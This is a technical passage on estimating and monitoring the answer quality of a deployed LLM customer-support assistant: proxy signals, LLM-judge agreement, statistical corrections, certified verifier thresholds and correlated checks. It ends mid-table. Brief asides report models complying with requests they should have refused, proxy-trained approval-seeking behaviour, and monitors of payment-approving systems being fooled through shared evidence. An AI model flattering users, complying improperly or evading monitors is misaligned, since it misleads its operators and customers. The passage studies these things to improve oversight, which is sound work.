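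Evidence that these monitors work is thin. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims came from vendors' websites. Coralogix, for example, cites use by more than 4,000 teams, which doesn't show that its monitoring catches faults in time. The existing evaluations mostly measured technical performance, and seldom measured whether monitoring helped the people running the system or improved business results.

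The most commonly reported difficulties arise after an alarm. Thirty-one sources reported difficulty finding the cause across connected components, and 30 reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills. Only ten sources offered ways to address unclear responsibilities or missing skills, while 18 offered ways to detect or measure drift, which only nine had reported as a difficulty. Rao and colleagues heard similar concerns at their workshops, where participants wanted agreed baselines and limits that would trigger a review. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone found an anomaly.

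Before the first alarm, the shop should name a person who must respond for each limit, a deadline, and the conditions under which that person may roll back a change without asking anyone. It can also run the monitor on past logs to see how often it raises false alarms. It can then change 2% of the drafts in a copy of those logs from accepted to held, and see how many days the monitor would take to detect a real fall of that size.

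## Estimating quality when the right answer is unknown

Experts can label only a small part of the shop's 100,000 weekly answers. For the rest, the shop depends on proxy signals, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | Customers' approval | Seconds to minutes | Unhappy customers click more often |
| Behaviour after the answer | Whether customers rephrase, edit, leave or ask for a person | Minutes to days | The same action can follow a good or a bad answer |
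| Later outcomes | Whether the answer held up in practice | Days to months | Outcomes exist only for answers that someone acted on |
| The generator's confidence | How likely the model rates its own answer to be right | None | Overconfidence |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Whether the model gives the same answer again | Seconds | Repeated mistakes look reliable |
| Judge scores | Whether another model finds the answer acceptable | Seconds | The judge misses errors it would make itself |

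### What customers click, write and do

Few people rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

The people who click are not typical. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's customers with a correct answer click thumbs-up, and 5% of those with a wrong answer click thumbs-down. The shop then gets 400 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, so the approval rate is 29% even though the assistant is right 80% of the time. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with a similar gap, where raw feedback suggested 34% quality and the corrected figure was 83%. The 83% also appears to be an estimate, not a count of expert labels.

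The shop could correct for this bias if it knew how much more readily unhappy customers click:

correct answers / wrong answers = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (click rate after wrong answers / click rate after correct ones).

With a tenfold difference in click rates, this gives 0.4 × 10 = 4 correct answers for each wrong one, or 80% accuracy. With a 2.5-fold difference, the same clicks give 50%. In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, the raw approval rate was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Models given rough prior information about clicking habits were off by 4 to 13 points, and those without it by 22 to 33. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can get this information from the feedback channel itself. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on both customers' habits and the quality of the answers, so the shop would need some labelled answers to separate the two.

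Asking everyone for a rating doesn't remove the problem. In the interviews that *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, people's ratings were much more lenient than their written comments, and the two correlated only weakly.

Customers' next messages give evidence about more answers than ratings do. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages. The model detected a positive or negative reaction on about 8% of turns, nearly all of them negative, and its labels matched human readers' labels 75% of the time. But the readers saw only the conversation, so they could not know what the developers felt. A developer's average sentiment also correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether they used the assistant again in the following weeks.

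Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested detectors that flag messages following a dissatisfying ChatGPT reply. The users themselves had marked which replies dissatisfied them. The researchers scored each detector by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that really followed a dissatisfying reply, averaged over strict and loose settings of the detector. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the best detector scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 given no examples scored 26%. The dataset had only 824 messages, so the ranking of the detectors is uncertain, but all of them did poorly.

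Automatic detection also misses feedback that human readers can see. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. Praise can also mislead, because some users thanked a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Similarly, a shop's customer might thank the assistant for a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

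Users' actions need as much interpretation as their words. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2026), in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, compared the chat assistant and the template search in Adobe Express, a design tool. Users reformulated their queries 44.4% of the time in the chat and 33.1% in the search. In the search, a new query usually meant the results were irrelevant. In the chat, it mostly meant the user wanted to adjust a design, for example to make it bluer. The chat's recorded abandonment rate of 59.5% was also inflated, because the logs recorded an export as a new session and counted the original one as abandoned. The share of chats with a "meaningful action" ranged from 7.6% to 40.5% depending on which actions the team counted, so an operator should choose its definitions before looking at the results. Edits are just as ambiguous, since a person may rewrite a draft to correct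 a fact or only to change its tone.

Requests for a human agent are easier to interpret if the operator counts transfers rather than offers to transfer. In an A/B test described in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but the share of conversations that reached a person barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%.

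A conversation that ends without a human agent may still leave the problem unsolved. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a new support agent at the company T-Tech with its older scripted bot on several measures. The share of conversations closed without a person rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Making human agents harder to reach could also raise that share, but repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's sampled interactions and 25.9% of the old bot's. The expert reviews are the strongest evidence of the three because they don't depend on what customers noticed.

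### Waiting for later outcomes

Some outcomes, such as the finance department refusing a promised refund, are close to ground truth but may take a month to arrive. In the earlier example of an outdated refund page, about 8,000 extra wrong answers would have reached customers before the first of these refusals.

The delay also makes recent weeks look better than they are, because fewer of their disputes have had time to arrive. The shop should compare answers over the same length of time, for example by counting only disputes that arrive within 30 days of each answer. Outcomes reveal only some mistakes. A customer who wrongly hears that a parcel doesn't qualify for a refund may never apply, so the finance department has no claim that could expose the mistake.

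Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested whether proxies can substitute for labels that arrive late. The experiment added artificial changes to a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the fraud labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected every change that affected the inputs, but none where the transactions looked the same and only their relation to fraud had changed. An outdated refund page is the same kind of fault as these undetected changes.

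### The generator's confidence and its agreement with itself

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, an operator might estimate that 90 are right. This works only if answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Solozobov warns that when the relation between inputs and correct outcomes changes, such estimates typically become too high. Longer reasoning may not help, since step-by-step reasoning raises a model's confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, according to work cited in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026).

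Another approach is to ask the same question several times and trust an answer that the model gives repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each run. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

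Ding also compared agreement with two measures of confidence on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance.

Newer models make fewer errors, but still repeat them. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, for example with reworded text or reordered options. They treated an answer as consistent if its agreement score, from 0 to 1, was at least 0.8.

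| Answers | Share of all answers | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 89.7% | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 10.3% | 34% |
| All | 100% | 8.7% |

Inconsistency is therefore a good reason to send an answer to a person. But 60% of the wrong answers were consistent, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Raising the limit would not catch these errors. Adding another company's model would catch only some of them, because the two models shared about 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would if their mistakes were independent. In the shop's case, two models that read the same outdated help page would probably give the same wrong deadline.

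### How closely judges agree with experts

Judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The table shows results from three recent sources.

| Source | Task | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) | Various healthcare tasks | Agreement of 66% to 96% in 13 studies, median 83%; Cohen's kappa of 0.59 to 0.88 in 10 studies | Varies by study |
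| *PRBench* (2025) | Checking professional answers against a rubric | Kappa of about 0.60 for the two best judges | Kappa of 0.59 |
| *InsightPro* (2026) | Rating 72 research ideas | Correlation of 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra | Correlation of 0.57 |

These averages can hide weaknesses on the most important points. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on every quality except soundness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to a Polish legal exam. It gave higher marks than the official committee and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee had identified. GPT-4o is now old, but the cause may persist in newer models. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite found that judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

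A single agreement figure also doesn't show which way the judge errs. An operator needs both the true-accept rate, t, and the false-accept rate, f, to know whether the judge overestimates or underestimates quality.

### How optimising a proxy weakens it

A proxy may track quality well on ordinary answers but fail on answers chosen, or produced by a model trained, to score highly on it. Selection and training favour both good answers and bad answers that the proxy overrates.

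Suppose the shop wants to review fewer rejected drafts, so it has the generator try up to five times until a draft scores at least 0.7. For simplicity, assume that the generator gets each question either always right or always wrong, and that the verifier's errors on different drafts are independent. Nearly every correct answer now gets through, but for questions the generator gets wrong, the chance that a wrong answer gets through rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. The accepted share rises from 78% to 88%, but the number of wrong answers that reach customers rises from 2,000 to about 8,200 a week, and the escaped-error share from 2.6% to 9.3%. In practice, the verifier would often reject the same mistake again, so the increase would probably be smaller.

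Training can have the same effect, as it did when OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their support agent partly to match templates based on human operators' answers. The judge of this quality, which they had checked against human labels, preferred that version to the final one in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But with real customers, the version trained on templates closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its reviewed conversations, compared with 0.9% of the final version's. Other differences in training may have contributed, but the judge's preference didn't predict which agent would do better with customers.

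An operator that optimises a proxy should keep an independent measure that nobody uses for training or selection, such as expert labels on a random sample. After optimising, the operator should also measure the proxy's errors again.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An operator that knows a judge's t and f can work backwards from the accepted share, p, to the true accuracy, a. The formula given earlier for the accepted share was

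p = (t − f) × a + f.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by t − f gives

a = (p − f) / (t − f) = (0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.80.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to correct for test errors when estimating how common a disease is. The operator gets p from the judge's verdicts on a large sample, and t and f from a calibration set.

The denominator, t − f, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. An error of one point in p changes the estimated accuracy by 1/J points, which is 1.2 points for the shop's verifier (J = 0.85) and 7 points for a judge with J = 0.14.

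Errors in t and f matter too. The formula that Lee and colleagues use for the variance of the estimate is, in the notation used here,

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/m_wrong + a² × t(1 − t)/m_correct] / J²,

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m_wrong and m_correct are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the first term. Once n is large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

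J can be low in practice. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini predicted people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. A shop's judge may do much better, because checking a refund deadline is easier than predicting someone's preference.

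If experts are available anyway, the shop could skip the judge and estimate accuracy from their labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this for the same number of labels. When 80% of the system's answers are right, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers needs a J of at least 0.78. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, but GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

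### Prediction-powered inference

The monitor described earlier, which corrects the judge's rate by its average difference from the experts' labels, uses prediction-powered inference. The same calculation works for accuracy as for an error rate. It doesn't need separate estimates of t and f, and it doesn't divide by J. A tuned version, called PPI++, also decides how much to rely on the judge:

accuracy = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers).

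Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. The operator chooses the λ that minimises the variance. That λ would be about 0.79 for the shop's verifier and 0.09 for a judge with t = 0.64 and f = 0.50.

The table applies the variance formulas from both papers to the shop, with 200 randomly chosen expert labels, 100,000 answers graded by the judge and a true accuracy of 80%.

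| Method | 95% interval with J = 0.85 | 95% interval with J = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.9 points | ±48 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 points | ±8.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.2 points | ±5.5 points |

All three corrections are more precise than expert labels alone when used with the good judge. With the weak judge, Rogan-Gladen is useless, ordinary prediction-powered inference is worse than using expert labels alone, and PPI++ gives the judge's labels little weight.

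Chen and colleagues prove that, for large random samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In their Chatbot Arena tests, which used 40 to 50 labels, 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the ordinary method and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

### The assumption behind each correction

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the calibration set's accuracy differs from that of live traffic. Suppose the shop deliberately built a calibration set in which half the answers are wrong. The verifier would accept 52.5% of all the answers in the set and the experts would accept 50%, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 2.5 points from 78% and estimate an accuracy of 75.5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 80%, because t and f don't depend on the proportion of wrong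 answers.

Rogan-Gladen assumes that t and f are the same on the calibration set as on the answers the operator wants to measure. The outdated refund page breaks this assumption, because the verifier accepts 95% of the newly wrong answers instead of the usual 10%. True accuracy falls to 78%, but a correction with the old t and f still gives 80%. The shop shouldn't assume that t and f carry over to a new generator either.

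Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the judge's errors, but the labelled answers must be a random sample of the traffic the operator wants to measure. If some answers were more likely to be selected, the operator has to give them less weight. With fresh, random labels from experts who know the new policy, the method's estimates would on average show the fall to 78%. Both methods assume that the experts' labels are right.

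Prediction-powered inference, preferably the tuned version, is the better choice for an operator that can regularly label a random sample of live answers. Rogan-Gladen suits an operator that has a fixed calibration set, a judge with a high J, and good reason to believe that the kinds of mistake haven't changed.

### Validating a proxy

If the shop wants to use rephrased questions as a warning of wrong answers, it should first define rephrasing, for example as a customer asking for the same information again within ten minutes. It should then draw one random sample of answers that were followed by a rephrased question and another of answers that weren't, and have experts label each answer as right or wrong without knowing which sample it came from.

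| Customer's next step | Answers that week | Answers labelled | Labelled answers that were wrong | Estimated wrong answers that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased the question | 10,000 | 300 | 150 | 5,000 |
| Did not rephrase it | 90,000 | 300 | 50 | 15,000 |

The sample of unflagged answers shows that the signal misses 75% of errors, because customers did not rephrase after 15,000 of the 20,000 wrong answers. It also flags 5,000 of the 80,000 correct answers, or about 6%. Labelling only the flagged answers would show that half of them were wrong, which would make the signal look useful while hiding the errors it misses. The shop should report both error rates with their uncertainty. Sampling error in the unflagged group alone means that the signal could be catching between 21% and 31% of wrong answers.

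The calculation has to scale each sample up to the size of its group. Of the 200 wrong answers among the 600 labelled, 150 had a flag, so without this scaling the signal would appear to catch 75% of errors instead of 25%.

Rephrasing would therefore help the shop find mistakes to review, since flagged answers are wrong two and a half times as often as answers overall. It would track accuracy poorly, because its J is only 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19. The shop should also check large topics separately, since customers may notice a wrong delivery date more often than a wrong refund deadline.

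Some signals, such as agreement among samples, are used to approve answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before relying on such a signal in a new field, and reporting the error rate among the approved answers. Naveed and colleagues list validating proxies among six priorities for improving monitoring.

The shop needs to repeat the validation because customers' habits and the assistant's mistakes change. It could label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged answers each week and recalculate the error rates every month from the latest 400 labels. It should also draw a larger sample after any change to the generator, the judge, the help pages or the chat window, where even moving the thumbs-down button could change who clicks it.

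## Setting the threshold of a verifier for one generator

The support assistant releases drafts that score at least 0.7. To choose that number, the shop has to know how many right and wrong answers the assistant would release at each threshold, and how much worse a released error is than an extra review.

### Measuring t and f at each candidate threshold

The shop runs generator A on a random sample of recent questions, say 500, with the prompt, documents and settings of the live system. It keeps every draft, including those the current threshold would hold back. Experts label each draft right or wrong without seeing its score, so that a high score can't sway them. The exact version of the verifier that will run in production then scores the same drafts.

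The drafts have to come from generator A because a verifier may catch one model's mistakes and miss another's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study of 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but they caught the same errors when those errors came from an external source.

Suppose 400 of the 500 drafts are correct and 100 are wrong. For each candidate threshold, the shop counts how many correct and how many wrong drafts score high enough to pass.

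| Threshold | Correct drafts accepted (of 400) | Wrong drafts accepted (of 100) | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 396 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 380 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 280 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The estimates of f are rough because they are based on only 100 wrong drafts. When the verifier accepts 10 of them, the 95% interval for f is about 5% to 18%.

### From t and f to the escaped-error share

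The earlier formula for the escaped-error share divides the wrong answers released by all answers released. With e for the generator's error rate, it becomes

escaped-error share = e × f / [e × f + (1 − e) × t].

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same result from Bayes' rule and restates it in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds before the check multiplied by t/f. Generator A writes 4 correct answers for each wrong one. At a threshold of 0.7, t/f is 9.5, so the shop releases 38 correct answers for each wrong one. One in 39 released answers is therefore wrong, which matches the 2.6% calculated earlier.

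The share of released answers that are wrong can differ a lot between topics even when t and f don't. In the earlier example, generator A gets 37% of refund questions wrong and 17% of the rest. At the same threshold, 5.8% of the released refund answers would be wrong, compared with 2.1% of the others.

### Choosing by cost

The next table applies the formula to all three thresholds. The unit of cost is one review, and a released error is assumed to cost as much as ten reviews.

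| Threshold | Released errors per 100 answers | Reviews per 100 answers | Escaped-error share | Cost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 7.0% | 74.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 2.6% | 42.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 43.4 | 1.1% | 49.4 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.7. Reviewing every answer would cost 100, and releasing every answer would cost 200.

The shop can choose a threshold without knowing whether avoiding an error is worth exactly ten reviews. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, suggest calculating how many extra reviews a stricter rule needs for each error it avoids. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 7.2 reviews and avoids 4 errors, or 1.8 reviews per error. Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 21.4 reviews and avoids 1.4 errors, or about 15 per error. So 0.7 is the best of the three as long as avoiding a released error is worth between 1.8 and 15 reviews. If avoiding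 a wrongly promised refund is worth 30, the shop could use 0.9 for refunds and keep 0.7 for questions about opening hours.

Brom and Weigang also prove that, when scores are calibrated probabilities, an answer should be released if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error), which is 0.9 here. The shop's scores are not calibrated, so applying that rule directly to them would be a mistake. Per 100 drafts, 20 correct answers and 1.4 wrong ones score between 0.7 and 0.9. About 93% of these answers are right, so they are worth releasing, but the rule would send them all to review. Between 0.5 and 0.7, only 44% are right.

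Many teams instead pick the threshold with the highest F1, which here combines the share of released answers that are right with the share of right answers that the system releases. F1 is about 0.96 at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.7, although 0.5 costs almost twice as much. F1 doesn't count the wrong answers that the verifier holds back, and it gives a released error about the same weight as an unnecessary review.

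### Allowing for luck in the calibration set

An operator may have a fixed limit on escaped errors, perhaps set by a contract or a regulator. It then wants the lowest threshold that meets the limit, since that sends the fewest answers to review. The error rate observed on the calibration set is a poor guide because it may be low by chance.

Suppose 400 labelled answers pass a threshold and 4 of them are wrong. The observed rate is 1%, but if the true rate were 2.3%, the shop would still see four or fewer errors 5% of the time. That makes 2.3% the one-sided 95% upper bound, which Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compute with the Clopper–Pearson method:

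upper bound = the rate r at which P(at most 4 errors in 400) = 0.05.

A simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives 1% + √(ln 20 / 800), or 7.1%. That bound is valid but so loose that a system using it withholds good answers. On a set of common-sense questions, with a 5% limit, Dong and Shinnou's system could release 66% of one small open model's answers using the exact bound and 45% using Hoeffding's.

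Choosing a threshold by its observed rate often fails. The lowest threshold whose observed rate meets the limit tends to have a true rate close to the limit, so it violates the limit about half the time, as Brom and Weigang argue. In their tests on models that choose from a list of options, thresholds based on observed rates missed the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while those set by Learn then Test, a method with a statistical guarantee, never did.

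Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found the same with language models that judged which of two summaries was better. The judges could leave pairs undecided, and the target was agreement with people on at least 90% of the pairs they decided. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, thresholds based on observed rates met that target in 47.5% to 79% of runs, depending on the judge. A cascade of three judges with thresholds based on upper bounds met it in 90.8%. The cascade decided 55.7% of pairs, only slightly fewer than the 57.7% decided by GPT-4 Turbo alone, the judge that met the target least often.

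### Learn then Test

Trying many thresholds creates the same problem as testing many slices. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can exceed 5%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Learn then Test* by treating the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that the true escaped-error share exceeds the limit. The operator rejects this hypothesis and certifies the threshold only if the calibration set contains too few errors for the hypothesis to be plausible.

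One way to control the overall risk is to divide the 5% among the candidate thresholds, which makes each test much stricter. Fixed-sequence testing can use the full 5% for every test. The operator lists the candidates before looking at the labels, tests them from highest to lowest, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

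With the shop's 500 labels and a limit of 5%, the sequence runs as follows.

| Threshold | Wrong among accepted drafts | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 of 283 (1.1%) | 2.7% | Passes |
| 0.7 | 10 of 390 (2.6%) | 4.3% | Passes |
| 0.5 | 30 of 426 (7.0%) | 9.4% | Fails, so the shop stops |

The guarantee covers every threshold that passed, so the shop can choose the cheaper of the two, 0.7, without weakening it.

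With a limit of 3%, only a threshold of 0.9 would pass, although the true share at 0.7 is 2.6%. To bring the upper bound at 0.7 below 3%, the shop would need about 5,300 labelled drafts with the same observed rate. Using 0.9 instead would add 21,400 reviews a week. If labelling a draft takes about as long as reviewing one, then within days the larger calibration set would save more review time than it took to label.

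A small calibration set may not be able to certify any threshold. Brom and Weigang calculate that a similar rule needs 58 accepted answers to support a 5% limit and 298 to support a 1% limit, even if none of those answers is wrong. When no threshold passes, the operator has to collect more labels, improve the verifier or accept a higher limit.

The stopping rule is easy to get wrong. Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides the risk among the candidate thresholds, but their printed algorithm doesn't. The algorithm also continues after a threshold fails and keeps the loosest one that passes. Brom and Weigang show that the guarantee holds for such a scan only when no threshold passes below one that has failed. An operator can check this condition on its own calibration set.

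### Conformal risk control

Learn then Test limits the chance of ending up with a bad threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average loss instead. In the shop's case, the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer that reaches the customer automatically and 0 for any other answer. The shop then picks the lowest threshold at which

(released errors in the calibration set + 1) / (labelled answers + 1) ≤ limit.

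Suppose released errors may make up at most 2.5% of all answers. A threshold of 0.7 passes, at 11/501 (2.2%), but 0.5 fails, at 31/501 (6.2%). The 1 added to each numerator and denominator allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is another released error.

This guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the shop might have drawn, so a threshold from an unlucky set can violate the limit for as long as it stays in use. Learn then Test is a better choice for an operator that sets a threshold once and keeps it for months.

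The method also requires a loss that never rises when the threshold gets stricter. The count of released errors meets this condition, but the escaped-error share may not, because a stricter threshold can remove more correct answers than wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the average loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that do not meet the condition, and *LEC* (2025) directly controls the expected error among accepted answers.

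### Why the guarantee belongs to one generator

Both methods assume that the calibration answers resemble the live ones, but not that the generator or the verifier is good. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the calibration answers together with next week's, their scores and labels would not show which were which. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that all the answers are independent draws from one distribution.

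A new generator breaks this condition. Dong and Shinnou state that the deployed model and the randomness in its outputs must stay fixed, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) also holds the model fixed. The shop's certificate for 0.7 therefore applies only to generator A with its current settings, verifier and mix of questions. After an upgrade, the escaped-error share might rise or fall, and the old calibration set no longer supports any guarantee about it.

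Thresholds certified for other kinds of detector have failed more often when the test data differed from the calibration data. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) certified thresholds with a 10% allowed chance of exceeding the limit. In simulations with random splits, at most 1% of runs exceeded it, but 9% to 30% did when the test data came from groups missing from the calibration set. The paper also tested a detector of AI-generated images on image generators it had not been calibrated for. With a 20% limit, no run failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and every run failed when it included all three. Using the strictest threshold required by any calibration group removed most of the failures, but in one simulation it cut the share of accepted inputs from 62% to 2%.

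A threshold can also fail when the input changes. Brom and Weigang calibrated a threshold for a commercial model in English to give 95% accuracy, but it reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings. On two new sets of about 3,000 items each, the bound-based rules, including Learn then Test, failed in two of six cases.

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound how far the average loss can rise after a shift, using the total variation distance between the calibration data and the live data. That distance depends on the labels as well as the scores, so the shop can't work it out from live scores alone.

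### Several checks in series

An operator might try to reduce escaped errors by adding more checks and releasing only the answers that pass all of them. Aksu proves that if the checks make independent mistakes, each one multiplies the odds of a correct answer by its own t/f, so a few mediocre checks can make a system very reliable.

Han works out what happens when the checks' mistakes are correlated. In the example, half the answers are wrong, and each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. The correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The table shows the results for 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 correct ones. "Reliability" means the share of accepted answers that are correct.

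| Number of checks | Wrong answers left if independent | Reliability | Wrong answers left if correlated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 76.9% | 300 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 91.7% | 153 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 97.4% | 95 | 91.3% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.2% | 66 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.8% | 49 | 95.3% |

With five checks, an operator that assumed independence would expect 99.8% reliability and get 95.3%, about 20 times as many errors as expected.

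Later checks are no worse than the first, but they accept a larger share of the errors that reach them because those errors are harder to catch. Suppose half of the 1,000 wrong answers are obvious mistakes, which each check accepts 5% of the time, and half are plausible ones, which it accepts 55% of the time. The first check accepts 25 obvious mistakes and 275 plausible ones, or 30% of the total. The second check receives mostly plausible mistakes, so it accepts about 51% of what it receives. In Han's model, the share of remaining errors accepted rises from 30% at the first check to 51%, 62%, 69% and 74% at the next four.

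Some errors may pass every check. If the shop's help page gives an outdated refund deadline, any check that relies on that page will approve the wrong answer, however many times the shop repeats the check. In Han's model, if half of all answers are wrong before checking and 10% of those wrong answers have errors of this kind, no number of checks can raise reliability above 91%.

More checks can even lower reliability if they also reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts, on average, 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. However, some wrong answers pass almost every time, and few correct answers do. Reliability peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62.3% with 20.

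Han's figures come from a mathematical model and simulated data, so they show the effect of a correlation of 0.3 but don't establish how strongly real checks are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides evidence from real models. Nine judges from seven model families labelled how pairs of sentences were related, and together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the 99.99% expected from independent judges. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The judges voted on labels instead of checking answers in series, but a series of checks also requires unanimous agreement, which was much weaker evidence here than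 it would be from independent judges.

The shop can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same wrong drafts from generator A. Suppose each check accepts 10 of 100. If their errors were independent, about one draft would pass both. If five do, the second check cuts released errors from 2,000 a week to 1,000, rather than to the 200 expected under independence. It might also send up to 4,000 more correct answers to review. If an error is worth ten reviews to prevent, the second check would still be worth adding. The shop should then treat the two checks as one verifier and use their measured joint t and f in the escaped-error formula. It would want several hundred wrong drafts for this measurement, because a count of five is too small to be reliable.

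Different kinds of model can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language-model judges and models built to choose among fixed options, so combining them in a cascade gained little. Giving the checks different evidence may help more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of systems that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. For the shop, a second check that looks up the refund rules in the finance department's system would probably catch more of the remaining errors than another judge reading the same help page.

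## How a new generator changes what a fixed threshold lets through

The shop's certificate for a threshold of 0.7 covers only generator A. Suppose the shop upgrades to generator B, which gets 10% of answers wrong instead of 20%, but makes more plausible mistakes. At 0.7, the verifier accepts 40% of B's wrong answers, compared with 10% of A's, and 97% of B's correct answers, compared with 95% of A's. The numbers for both generators are illustrative.

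| Answers per week, generator B | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
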